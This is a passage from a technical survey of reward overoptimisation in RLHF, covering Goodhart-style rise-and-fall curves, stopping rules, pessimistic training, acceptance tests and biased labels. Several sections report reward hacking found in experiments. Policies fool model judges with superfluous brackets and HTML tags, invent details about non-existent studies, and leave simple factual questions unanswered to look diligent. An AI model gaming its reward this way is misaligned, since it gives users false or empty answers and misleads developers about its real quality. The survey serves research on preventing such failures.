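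Finite sets of policies are different. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that can clean three equally important rooms. Rewarding it for the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is safe, because no plan with a higher reward cleans fewer rooms. Rewarding it only for the attic is unsafe, because the robot would then prefer cleaning the attic alone to cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen. They prove that any finite set of policies has some non-trivial, non-equivalent reward that is safe in this sense. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition that the original statement lacks, which is that the policies' visit counts (how often they take each action in each state) must not all lie on one line. A developer choosing between a few saved checkpoints has a finite set of policies, but the theorem guarantees only that some safe reward exists, not that the developer's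 reward is safe.

### A stopping rule

If the true value is likely to rise before it falls, a developer could try to stop before the decline. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses the geometry of policies to derive a rule for when to stop.

For a single prompt, a policy is a point whose coordinates are the response probabilities. The possible policies form a solid with flat faces, and each reward is a direction in that space. Steepest ascent moves the policy in the direction of the learned reward until it reaches a face, where some probability is zero, and then moves it along the face. If the angle between the true and learned rewards is less than 90°, both values rise until the policy reaches the face. Moving along the face changes the direction, which may lower the true value.

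Let φ be the angle between a move and the learned reward. The learned value then rises by ‖r̂‖ cos φ per unit of distance, where ‖r̂‖ is the length of the learned reward vector after subtracting its average. Suppose the developer knows that the true reward is within an angle θ of the learned one. The move can't lower any reward in that range as long as φ + θ is at most 90°, which is the same as cos φ ≥ sin θ. The rule is therefore to stop before the first update for which

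[Ĵ(π_new) − Ĵ(π_old)] / ‖π_new − π_old‖ < ‖r̂‖ · sin θ.

Under this rule, the developer stops when the learned value rises too slowly relative to how far the policy moves. Karwowski and colleagues also prove the rule for tasks with many steps, using visit counts in place of response probabilities. In 30,400 runs on small simulated tasks, the true value rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases, and the rule prevented every such fall. However, stopping early lost an average of between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the type and size of the task.

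The rule needs a value for θ, which can't be determined from the learned reward alone. In the four-response example, the angle is 74.5° even though the correlation is 0.99, because the angle weights every response equally, however rare it is. With that θ, the rule requires a gain of at least 0.654 per unit of distance. The first update achieves 0.484, so the rule would prevent any training, and the whole rise from 0.349 to 0.955 would be lost. If the developer instead took θ from the correlation, the angle would be about 7° and the threshold would be 0.086. The gain per unit of distance never falls below 0.14, so training would continue until it reached the exploit.

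### Heavy-tailed errors

How well a KL penalty prevents exploits depends on how quickly scores become rarer as they get higher. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the learned reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, there are policies with an arbitrarily high learned value and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference.

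A new policy can raise the average score with little KL divergence from the old one by making an extreme score slightly less rare. Suppose the probability of a score above x is 1/x², and the new policy raises it to 10/x, which adds roughly 10 points or more to the average score. For x = 1,000, the probability rises from one in a million to 1%, and the KL divergence is 0.08. For x = 1,000,000, the probability rises from one in a trillion to one in 100,000, and the KL divergence is only 0.00015. If the old policy's probability of exceeding x were e^(−x), the KL divergence would be about 10 in both cases.

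In the case that departs least from the original model, only one response in 100,000 has changed. The learned value has risen sharply, but the true value is about the same as before training, unless true rewards can also be enormous. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Their theorem shows only that such policies exist, and training may not find them.

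Light-tailed errors can be harmless. If the errors are also independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, the optimal policy's true value grows without limit as the penalty weakens. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that independence probably fails in practice, and it fails in the four-response example, where a worthless response has the largest error.

They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, though one test on random text was ambiguous. They then searched for token sequences that the larger model scored highly. Outputting the best of these 1% of the time would have raised the average score by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of about 13. Capping the reward prevents this failure, so a judge that scores from 1 to 5 can't cause it. But a cap doesn't prevent ordinary overoptimisation,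 since the learned rewards in the four-response example never exceed 1 and the true value still collapses.

### The 2022 curves

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first systematic measurements of this rise and fall in language models. Human labels were too expensive for so many measurements, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the ground truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used most of these to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and scored the results with the large one. Later researchers call a model used this way a gold reward model.

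They compared reinforcement learning with best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest learned reward. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gain in gold reward closely followed

best-of-n: d · (α − β · d)
reinforcement learning: d · (α − β · log d),

with separate values of α and β for each method. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = α / 2β for best-of-n and at d = exp(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. The whole gain is gone at twice the peak distance in the first case and about 2.7 times in the second. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it successfully up to n = 60,000.

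With larger reward models, gold scores were higher and declined more slowly. For reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same for all reward model sizes, but β varied. Training the reward models on more comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 they were barely better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early. It didn't raise the gold reward at a given divergence, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

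Simple noise can't explain these curves. If the true rewards were normally distributed and the learned reward only added independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for a high score would always raise the expected true reward, though by less than the increase in score. The observed fall in true reward requires another kind of error, such as the one involved in the exploit.

The pattern also appears in methods without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement learning curve to methods that train a policy directly on preference pairs, using GPT-4's judgements as the gold standard. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that such methods can deteriorate before finishing one pass through the data.

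### Current reward models

Measurements from 2026 still show learned scores rising without a matching rise in quality. Quality then either falls or only levels off, depending on the reward model and the training method.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the 2022 design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and learned reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion. They wanted to know how the height of the peak depends on the number of comparisons, M. In their theoretical model, the true rewards of different responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. No policy within a KL divergence K of the start can then gain more than

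σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } ),

where p is the fraction of responses relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the start can't raise this limit, so they recommend a KL budget that grows like log(pM). More data helps slowly. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit set by the data by only 37%.

In their experiments, the peak gain did grow roughly as √(log M), while M and √M fitted far worse. Log M fitted almost as well, and slightly better for the smallest model with noisy labels. They selected or reweighted responses from a fixed pool of 8,192 per prompt and didn't train a policy, so the result applies to nearly exact optimisation and doesn't include the effects of gradient training.

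Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained policies with a mild KL penalty and used two 8-billion-parameter reward models as the gold standard. After 600 steps, between 41% and 66% of the rise in learned reward was not matched by a rise in gold reward. But gold reward levelled off instead of collapsing, and ended at most 0.10 standard deviations below its peak. They attribute this to the KL penalty, because gold reward fell further with a weaker penalty than with stronger ones, though they tried each of those settings in only a few runs.

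Serious changes can occur even when the average is stable. The two learned reward models in this experiment were equally accurate, and neither checked facts. One rewarded confident detail, and policies trained on it invented details about non-existent studies, laws and companies in at least 97% of tests. The other rewarded a show of diligence, and one policy trained on it left 98% of simple factual questions unanswered, usually explaining how to look up the answer instead. That policy's share of correct answers fell from 35% to 2%.

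### Rubrics and model judges

Many developers now use a language model as the judge. Some give it a rubric, a list of criteria for each prompt, and reward the policy for the share of criteria that the judge marks as met. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models this way with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they used a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to score the policies on separate benchmarks. The table gives these scores in per cent.

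| Policy size | Medical, peak | Medical, steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| 4 billion | 27.9 | 23.2 | 63.2 | 41.6 |
| 1.7 billion | 19.8 | 16.3 | 50.3 | 34.4 |

In all six runs, the stronger judge's score rose and then fell. For the largest model on medical questions, it peaked around step 240, while the training judge's score on the same benchmark kept rising to 72%. Yang and colleagues point out that a constant bias in either judge couldn't make one score fall while the other rises. Ignoring a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each step helped, but the largest model's science score still fell from its peak by 18.0 points with 30% ignored and 16.4 with 50%, compared with 21.5 when none were ignored.

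A more accurate judge can delay the decline, or prevent it for the length of a training run. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4o-mini with the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as training judges, and checked both against a panel of three frontier models. It measured the share of criteria newly satisfied according to the training judge that the whole panel rejected. On medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65% under the weaker judge and stayed between 15% and 21% under the stronger one. On a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with the weaker judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the other policy was still improving when training ended.

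*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) compares judges' verdicts with the correct answers to school mathematics problems. Wang trained small Qwen2.5 policies on such problems without a KL penalty, rewarding them when a judge that couldn't see the correct answer accepted their solution. These are the results for a 0.5-billion-parameter policy on 200 new problems.

| Judge | Accepted, start | Accepted, step 150 | Correct, start | Correct, step 150 |
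|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 62% | 100% | 33% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 68% | 100% | 33% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 57% | 91% | 33% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 47% | 58% | 33% | 33% |

There is hardly any initial rise here. The judges aren't the only reason, because rewarding this policy for correct answers didn't detectably help it in 150 steps either. A larger policy gained 5.4 points when rewarded for correct answers, but no detectable amount when rewarded by any of the judges. Some of the mistakes the judges accepted were obvious. In one solution that the largest Qwen judge accepted, every step was right until the policy added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

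Showing the judge the correct answer doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports an experiment on the same kind of problems in which the judge had the answer, but the policy learned to fool it by adding superfluous brackets and HTML tags. The judge's scores rose sharply, but accuracy peaked early. A KL penalty prevented the worst of this.

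A judge's accuracy before training doesn't reliably predict how well it will work as a reward. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained judges of creative writing with and without reasoning before the verdict. The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed set of stories, but in seven of eight comparisons they produced worse policies, as rated by a larger gold judge. With 4-billion-parameter models, the policy trained by the reasoning judge peaked at a rating of 803 and fell to 501 by step 460, while the other judge's policy reached 961. The gold judge also didn't reason first, which may have favoured policies trained by non-reasoning judges, and a smaller check with a different judge was inconclusive.

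All these experiments except the mathematics ones use another model in place of the true reward, and the choice of model can reverse the result. Mahmoud and colleagues found that even after training with the strong judge, frontier models preferred the trained policy when they used the rubric and the original when they didn't. The trained policy covered more of the listed points, but its responses were less accurate, less concise and less relevant, which the rubric didn't penalise.

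## Lower bounds estimated from human judgements

The ascent proof would apply to the true value J if a developer could build a function that never exceeds J and equals it at the current policy. Human comparisons make this possible, up to a chosen probability of error. A developer can use them before updating the policy, to work out which reward functions are still plausible, or afterwards, to test whether J has increased.

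### The worst case over plausible rewards

Standard training keeps only the reward function that fits the comparisons best. The pessimistic approach keeps a whole set of plausible ones, R, called a confidence set, which contains the true reward with probability at least 1 − δ. For any reward function s in R, let J_s(π) be the average of s over the responses of policy π. The worst-case gain of a new policy is

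G(π) = min over s in R of [ J_s(π) − J_s(π_old) ].

If R contains the true reward, the true gain is one of the gains in this minimum, so J(π) ≥ J(π_old) + G(π). The two sides are equal at π = π_old, where every gain is zero. The right-hand side is therefore a minoriser of the true value, and any policy whose worst-case gain G(π) is at least zero is at least as good as the old one.

The risk of error doesn't add up over repeated steps. R contains the true reward with probability at least 1 − δ, and if it does, every step is safe, however many there are. Training stops when no policy has a positive worst-case gain, and only more data can then allow further steps.

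### A linear reward model

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, worked out the case where the true reward is linear, r(x, y) = θ · φ(x, y). The feature vector φ(x, y) has d entries and is known. In practice it could come from a language model without its final layer. Their method has four steps:

1. Fit θ̂ to n comparisons by maximum likelihood under the Bradley-Terry model.
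2. Compute Σ, the average of (φ(x, y₁) − φ(x, y₀))(φ(x, y₁) − φ(x, y₀))ᵀ over the compared pairs. It records the directions in feature space that the comparisons tested.
3. Keep every θ within a distance f of θ̂, measuring distance so that well-tested directions count for more. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true θ is in this set if f = C · √( (d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n) + λB² ).
4. Choose the policy with the highest worst-case value, (φ̄(π) − v) · θ̂ − f · ‖(Σ + λI)^(−1/2) (φ̄(π) − v)‖.

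Here φ̄(π) is the average feature vector of the policy's responses, B is an upper bound on the length of θ, and λ is a small positive number that keeps the matrix invertible. The developer chooses the baseline vector v. The last term is large when the policy's responses differ from the baseline in ways that the comparisons rarely covered.

Suppose responses of type A beat the reference policy's responses in 600 of 1,000 comparisons, and responses of type B beat them in 3 of 4. The estimated leads on the Bradley-Terry scale are 0.41 for A and 1.10 for B, so a policy trained on the best estimate would switch to B. The standard errors are 0.065 and 1.15, which give one-sided 95% lower limits of 0.30 and −0.80, though the normal approximation is crude with only four comparisons. A pessimistic policy, trained on these lower limits, would switch to A instead. If B were the only alternative, it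 would stay with the reference policy, because B's lower limit is below zero, the reference policy's lead over itself.

This works because the calculation uses leads over the reference, which cancel the constant that all the scores share. Comparisons can't determine that constant, so without a baseline its uncertainty dominates the penalties. Suppose the constant is uncertain by 10 points. The distance formula combines independent uncertainties by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, so A's penalty becomes √(10² + 0.11²) ≈ 10.00 and B's becomes √(10² + 1.90²) ≈ 10.18. The worst-case values are then −9.60 for A and −9.08 for B, so the method picks B even though B's lead is much less certain.

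Zhu and colleagues subtract v for this reason and suggest using the most common feature vector in the data. Setting v to φ̄(π_ref), the reference policy's average features, makes the lower bound touch the objective again at the reference policy. Their theorem assumes Bradley-Terry preferences, known and bounded features, and a bounded θ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen policy's true value falls short of that of any comparison policy π*, including the best one, by at most a constant times f · ‖(Σ + λI)^(−1/2) (φ̄(π*) − v)‖. If v = φ̄(π_ref) and the comparison policy is the reference, this bound is zero, so the new policy is no worse than the reference.

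The pessimistic policy's shortfall against a better policy is small only if the data cover the better policy's responses. Its advantage over ordinary training is that the data needn't cover every other policy too. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four possible responses to show the difference. Always giving the response with the highest estimated score loses at least 0.1 on average, however large the number of comparisons n, while the pessimistic policy's loss shrinks like 1/√n.

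The width f is hard to use directly. The theorem gives no numerical value for C, and γ shrinks exponentially as the possible range of scores grows. If the largest possible score rises from 1 to 5, achieving the same width takes about 875 times as many comparisons, because annotators who almost always prefer one response reveal little about how much better it is. When the reward model is a full neural network, the worst case also has no simple formula. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the usual penalty for leaving the reference policy can act as a substitute.

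### Penalising chi-squared divergence

The KL penalty is a poor substitute, according to Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*. They replace it with one based on the chi-squared divergence, and a short calculation shows why that divergence is the natural choice. Let e = r̂ − r be the reward model's error and s its standard deviation over the reference policy's responses to a prompt. The error in the estimated gain is the sum of (π(y) − π_ref(y)) · e(y), and the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limits it:

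J(π) − J(π_ref) ≥ Ĵ(π) − Ĵ(π_ref) − s · √χ²(π ‖ π_ref).

Any constant in the scores cancels, and both sides are zero at π = π_ref, so this again gives a minoriser of the true value. Developers can't observe r, so they have to estimate s from the comparisons.

In the example with bad, fair and good responses and a rare exploit, s is 0.118. The table shows the bound applied to repeated reward-weighted updates.

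| Updates | Gain in learned value | Penalty | Guaranteed gain | Gain in true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.218 | 0.092 | 0.127 | 0.301 |
| 5 | 0.405 | 0.203 | 0.203 | 0.576 |
| 10 | 0.445 | 0.274 | 0.171 | 0.600 |
| 15 | 0.464 | 0.505 | −0.040 | 0.526 |
| 20 | 0.500 | 1.138 | −0.637 | 0.347 |

The guaranteed gain is highest after five updates. Stopping there would give a true value of 0.925, close to the peak of 0.955 and long before the exploit dominates. The chi-squared divergence is very sensitive to the exploit because the exploit's initial probability was one in a thousand.

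The bound equals the true value only at the reference policy. To guarantee that a later step improves on the policy just before it, a developer would need to know the spread of the errors under that earlier policy, but the comparisons may not cover that policy's responses.

Huang and colleagues implement the penalty by changing one line of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO treats β log(π / π_ref) as the policy's implicit reward. Their method, χPO, replaces this with β(π / π_ref + log(π / π_ref)), which penalises both divergences. With true rewards between 0 and R_max, the optimal policy under a KL penalty can make a response up to exp(R_max / β) times as likely as under π_ref. Under the combined penalty, the limit is roughly 1 + R_max / β. For R_max / β = 10, these limits are about 22,000 and 11.

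Their guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − δ and for every comparison policy π*. If β suits that policy,

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ c · V · e^(2R_max) · √( (1 + χ²(π* ‖ π_ref)) · log(|Π| / δ) / n ),

where π̂ is the trained policy, c is a constant, |Π| is the number of policies the model can represent, and V limits the differences between implicit rewards. The assumptions are that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, that the reference policy wrote both responses in every pair, and that the model can represent the optimal policy under the combined penalty.

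When the comparison policy is the reference itself, the divergence is zero but the right-hand side isn't. Huang and colleagues therefore describe the trained policy as "never much worse" than the reference, which is a weaker guarantee than EM's. The allowed shortfall shrinks as n grows, but the factor e^(2R_max) can make it enormous. Raising R_max from 1 to 5 multiplies the number of comparisons needed for the same shortfall by almost nine million, even if V stays the same. Huang and colleagues describe this exponential as an intrinsic feature of the Bradley-Terry model. The best β also depends on the comparison policy's divergence, which is unknown, and they say it is unclear how to choose β from data.

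### Responses from other models

Developers often train on comparisons of responses that other models wrote. The popular UltraFeedback dataset includes responses from GPT-4, whose probabilities outsiders can't compute, so the χPO guarantee no longer applies. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) propose PEPO for this case. It splits the comparisons into L equal parts and trains a cautious version of DPO on each. It then gives each response a probability proportional to the lowest that any of the L policies assigns to it, after correcting for the policies' arbitrary constants. A response that only some of the policies favour therefore stays rare.

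The theorem covers only the tabular case, in which every response to every prompt has its own adjustable probability. Preferences must follow the Bradley-Terry model. With probability at least 1 − δ, and for any comparison policy π*, the shortfall is at most of order

√( C* · e^(R_max) · |X| · |A|² · log(1/δ) / N ),

up to logarithmic factors and powers of R_max. Here N is the number of comparisons, |X| the number of prompts, |A| the number of responses, and C* the average of π*(y) / π_data(y) over the responses of π*, where π_data is the unknown distribution that produced the data. The shortfall is in the true value minus a KL penalty. For the reference policy the penalty is zero, so the bound also limits how far the true value can fall below the reference's. But C* can be large even for the reference policy, if the other models rarely write the responses it gives.

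These conditions are far from practice. A language model has so many possible responses that a bound containing |A|² is uninformative for realistic N. Even with only 100 prompts, 10 responses and δ = 0.05, the theorem requires 43 policies, but the experiments used only two or three. In the experiments, DPO's win rate against the initial model rose for a few epochs and then dropped, while PEPO's rose and levelled off. At their best epochs on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, PEPO beat the initial Llama model in 76.1% of comparisons and χPO did so in 70.7%.

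PEPO also produces a rule for combining several networks, not a single network that could start another round, so Barla and colleagues recommend it only as the last step of training. They leave open whether any method of this type can handle both an unknown data distribution and general neural networks.

### Ensembles of reward models

A cheaper approximation to a confidence set is an ensemble, a handful of reward models trained with different random seeds or on different data. The policy then trains on the lowest of their scores, or on the average minus a penalty for disagreement. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive these rules from a distributional reward model, which outputs a probability distribution over scores. They replace the score with

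−β log E[ exp(−r / β) ],

where the average runs over that distribution. As β grows, this approaches the mean score, and as β approaches zero, it approaches the lowest. For a normal distribution it is exactly the mean minus the variance divided by 2β.

Suppose eight of ten reward models give a response 2 points and the other two give it −1, for a mean of 1.4. At β = 1, the exact formula gives 0.43 and the normal approximation gives 0.60. At β = 0.1, the exact formula gives −0.84, but the approximation gives −6.6, far below any model's score. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the approximation for small ensembles, although with five members the estimated variance has a relative error of about 71%.

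These numbers are lower bounds on the true reward only if disagreement between the models reflects how wrong they are, so none of them is a confidence limit. Models fitted to the same comparisons can make the same errors. If annotators prefer confident wrong answers, every model learns to score those answers highly, the variance between the scores is close to zero, and even the lowest score is too high.

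Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found in experiments that ensembles of reward models reduced overoptimisation, especially when the members came from separate pretraining runs, but some kinds of reward hacking persisted because all the members made similar errors. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if the members' errors average out to zero, the true reward of the trained policy approaches the optimum at a rate of 1/√n as the number of members n grows, but if they share a bias, the policy approaches the optimum for the biased reward. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), several language models jointly judged solutions to school mathematics problems. Accuracy rose at first, but late in training it fell while the ensemble's reward kept rising.

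### Testing each new policy

An acceptance test does not depend on how the new policy was produced. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) introduced a method with such a test for reinforcement learning with observed rewards. It uses a fifth of the recorded data to find one candidate policy and the rest to compute a lower confidence limit on that candidate's value. If the limit reaches a baseline set by the user, the algorithm returns the candidate; otherwise it returns "No Solution Found". If the confidence limit is valid, the probability of returning a policy whose value is below the baseline is at most δ.

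The split matters because a search over many policies tends to find one that looks good by luck. Testing even two policies on the same data can double the error rate from δ to 2δ.

Thomas and colleagues evaluate candidate policies on old data by multiplying each recorded reward by the ratio of the new policy's probability to the old one's. This is impractical for long responses because the ratios can become so large that a few responses dominate the estimate. If each of 1,000 tokens becomes 1% more probable, the ratio is about 21,000. For a language model, it is simpler to collect new comparisons. Both policies answer the same new prompts, and annotators choose between the answers without knowing which policy wrote each one. The developer adopts the new policy only if the lower confidence limit on its win rate exceeds 50%. Ascent-based Monte Carlo EM uses the same form of test, but with the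 estimated gain in the surrogate instead of human judgements.

For example, 2,060 wins in 4,000 comparisons is a win rate of 51.5%, with a one-sided 95% lower limit of 50.2%, so the new policy passes. With 2,040 wins, the limit is 49.7%, so the developer keeps the old policy.

The comparisons needed depend on how small an improvement the test should detect. For a true win rate w and a power of 80% (an 80% chance that a genuine improvement passes), the number is about

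n = [ (0.5 · z_α + 0.84 · √(w(1 − w))) / (w − 0.5) ]²,

where z_α is 1.645 for a one-sided 5% test. A developer who plans k steps and wants a 5% limit on the chance of any wrong acceptance can test each at 5% / k. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*, confirms that the error over k steps is at most kδ, correcting the original paper's figure of 2δ. The table gives the comparisons per test.

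| True win rate | One test at 5% | Each of 10 tests | Each of 100 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 15,500 | 29,200 | 42,700 |
| 52% | 3,900 | 7,300 | 10,700 |
| 55% | 620 | 1,200 | 1,700 |
| 60% | 150 | 290 | 420 |

Testing ten steps that each win 52% of the time would take about 73,000 comparisons in total, and on average the tests would still miss two of the ten improvements. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the ten leads add up to a win rate of 69% against the original policy, which a single test at the end could detect with about 40 comparisons. But that test would miss a decline in the last few steps if the final policy was still better than the original.

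A higher win rate also doesn't guarantee a higher average true reward. Suppose the new policy's true reward is one point higher on 90% of prompts and ten points lower on the rest. Under the Bradley-Terry model it wins about 66% of comparisons, although its average true reward is 0.1 lower. To test the average, annotators would have to rate responses on a scale that captures how bad the worst ones are.

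### Testing against a learned cost

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) applies the 2015 approach to language models. Its algorithm fits a reward model to judgements about which response is more helpful, and a cost model to judgements about which is more harmful. Training maximises the reward while keeping a pessimistic estimate of the average cost below a threshold. The algorithm then tests the trained policy on held-out prompts and returns it only if an upper confidence limit on the average cost is below the threshold.

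The theorem limits the probability of returning an unsafe policy to δ, where "unsafe" means that the average score from the learned cost model is too high. The final test uses no human labels, so the guarantee does not account for the cost model's errors. The theorem also assumes that the average score is normally distributed and that users' prompts resemble the test prompts.

The threshold of zero average cost has no fixed meaning in terms of harm, because Chittepu and colleagues fit the cost model with the plain Bradley-Terry objective, which does not determine where zero falls on the cost scale. They omit the terms that an earlier method, Safe RLHF, used to push harmful responses up the scale and harmless ones down.

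In 30 trials with δ = 0.1, the algorithm never returned a policy that failed the cost criterion on a large held-out set. In a separate check on 100 prompts, GPT-4 rated the new method's response as less harmful in 46 cases and Safe RLHF's in 29, with 25 ties. This is some evidence that the policy is safer by another standard, but the theorem doesn't cover that standard.

Human judgements could replace the cost scores in the final test. If annotators check 299 randomly chosen responses and find none harmful, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of responses are harmful by the annotators' standard. This calculation doesn't assume a normal distribution or require a cost model.

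### When the labels are wrong

The analysis so far treats human choices as evidence about the true reward. Random mistakes weaken that evidence but don't bias a comparison between two policies. If annotators pick the wrong response 20% of the time regardless of which policy wrote it, a true win rate of 52% appears as 51.2%. A policy that is no better still scores 50%, so the test remains valid, but it needs about 10,700 comparisons instead of 3,900 to detect the improvement.

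Annotators also differ in reliability. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, multiply the difference in reward between two responses by a reliability factor that depends on the annotator's characteristics. An annotator with a factor near zero chooses almost at random, and one with a negative factor tends to choose the worse response. They estimate the reward and the reliability together and derive confidence intervals for the reward. In simulations where the data followed the model, nominal 95% intervals contained the true parameters about 95% of the time.

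They use the lower limits of these intervals for a pessimistic form of best-of-N sampling, which picks the response with the highest lower limit. For large enough samples, the chosen response's average shortfall from the best of the N candidates shrinks like 1/√n, with probability at least 1 − δ − 1/n. The theorem assumes a linear reward, a starting estimate close to the truth, and data that cover the best candidates.

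In the reliability model, reversing the sign of every reward and every reliability factor leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged, so comparisons alone can't show whether the annotators are mostly right or mostly wrong. Liu, Lu and Sun resolve this by fixing part of the reliability function in advance.

A bias that all annotators share is worse, because it becomes part of the estimated reward. Suppose a new policy would win 49% of comparisons on quality alone, but annotators' preference for its longer answers raises this to 52%. With 3,900 comparisons, the test accepts this worse policy about 80% of the time, and with more comparisons it almost always accepts it. More comparisons also shrink a confidence set around the biased reward. To correct the bias, developers need a different kind of measurement, such as fact-checking by experts.

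Preferences may also fail to fit any single reward. Suppose a third of annotators rank three policies A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two-thirds of the time. A developer who starts with A could move to C, then to B, then back to A, and every move would pass an acceptance test that compares the candidate with the current policy. A test that also required each candidate to beat the original policy would block the second move, because B beats A only a third of the time.

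Pessimism is more vulnerable here, since a confidence set built on the Bradley-Terry model may exclude every accurate description of these annotators. An alternative is to drop the single reward and look for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In the example, this is an equal mixture of A, B and C. But Huang and colleagues prove that, for general preferences, no algorithm can find such a policy from data that cover only one comparison policy well. Their own algorithm for general preferences, which has the policy repeatedly compete against itself, needs broader coverage.

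## When the reward model is retrained between steps

A frozen reward model becomes less reliable during training because the policy drifts from the responses that annotators compared. Developers therefore often pause training to gather or construct comparisons of the current policy's responses, retrain the reward model, and then continue.

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) explain in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that more comparisons of the original responses may not solve the problem. A reward model too simple to match the true reward everywhere can only approximate it, and the best approximation depends on which responses the model is trained on. Even with unlimited comparisons of the first policy's responses, the resulting model is generally not the best one for a later policy.

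### Why the inequalities no longer join

Let Ĵ_t be the average score under the reward model used in round t. Two rounds of successful training give

Ĵ_1(π_1) ≥ Ĵ_1(π_0) and Ĵ_2(π_2) ≥ Ĵ_2(π_1).

With a frozen reward model, Ĵ_1 and Ĵ_2 are the same function, so the two inequalities combine into one. After retraining, Ĵ_1(π_1) and Ĵ_2(π_1) are scores from different models, and the proof does not relate them.

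Suppose the best answers are 200 words long, and quality falls with the square of the distance from that length, so an answer that is 100 words too short or too long loses one point. The reward model can only fit a straight line to quality as a function of length. At first the policy's answers average 100 words, and fitting the reward model to accurate labels gives a line that rises by two points per 100 words. If training lengthens the answers by 100 words for each point of slope, they reach an average of 300 words and the learned value rises by four points. Retraining the reward model on accurate labels for these longer answers gives a line that falls by two points per 100 words. The next round of policy training then brings the average back to 100 words, and the learned value again rises by four points.

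The learned value rises by four points in every round, but the true value is the same at the end of each round as at the start. If the steps were 10% larger, the average length would be 320 words after the first round, 56 after the second and 373 after the third, and the loss of quality would grow from 1.00 to 2.99 points. If the steps were half their original size, the average length would reach 200 words in one round.

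The true value J is the same function in every round, so gains in J do add up. An exact reward-weighted update raises J if the learned and true rewards have a positive covariance under the current policy. Suppose that, for a single prompt, the reward model is the least-squares fit to the true rewards of the current policy's responses, and that the fit can rescale and shift all its scores. Its errors are then uncorrelated with its scores, so the covariance equals the variance of the scores, and

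J(π_t) − J(π_{t−1}) = Var(r̂_t) / Ĵ_t(π_{t−1}) ≥ 0,

after shifting the scores to make them non-negative. A Bradley-Terry fit to unlimited comparisons has a similar property. If it can rescale its scores, annotators will prefer the updated policy to the old one at least half the time.

This guarantee applies when the reward model is retrained before each policy update, each update is exact, and there are unlimited accurate labels for the current policy's responses. Ackermann and colleagues consider retraining after every policy update computationally infeasible, and their language-model experiments normally used 100,000 training samples between retrainings. In that interval, the policy can start producing responses very different from those the reward model was fitted to.

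### Mutual-Taught

Collecting human comparisons in every round is expensive. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (Shi, Huang et al., 2025) proposes a method modelled on EM that needs no new human labels.

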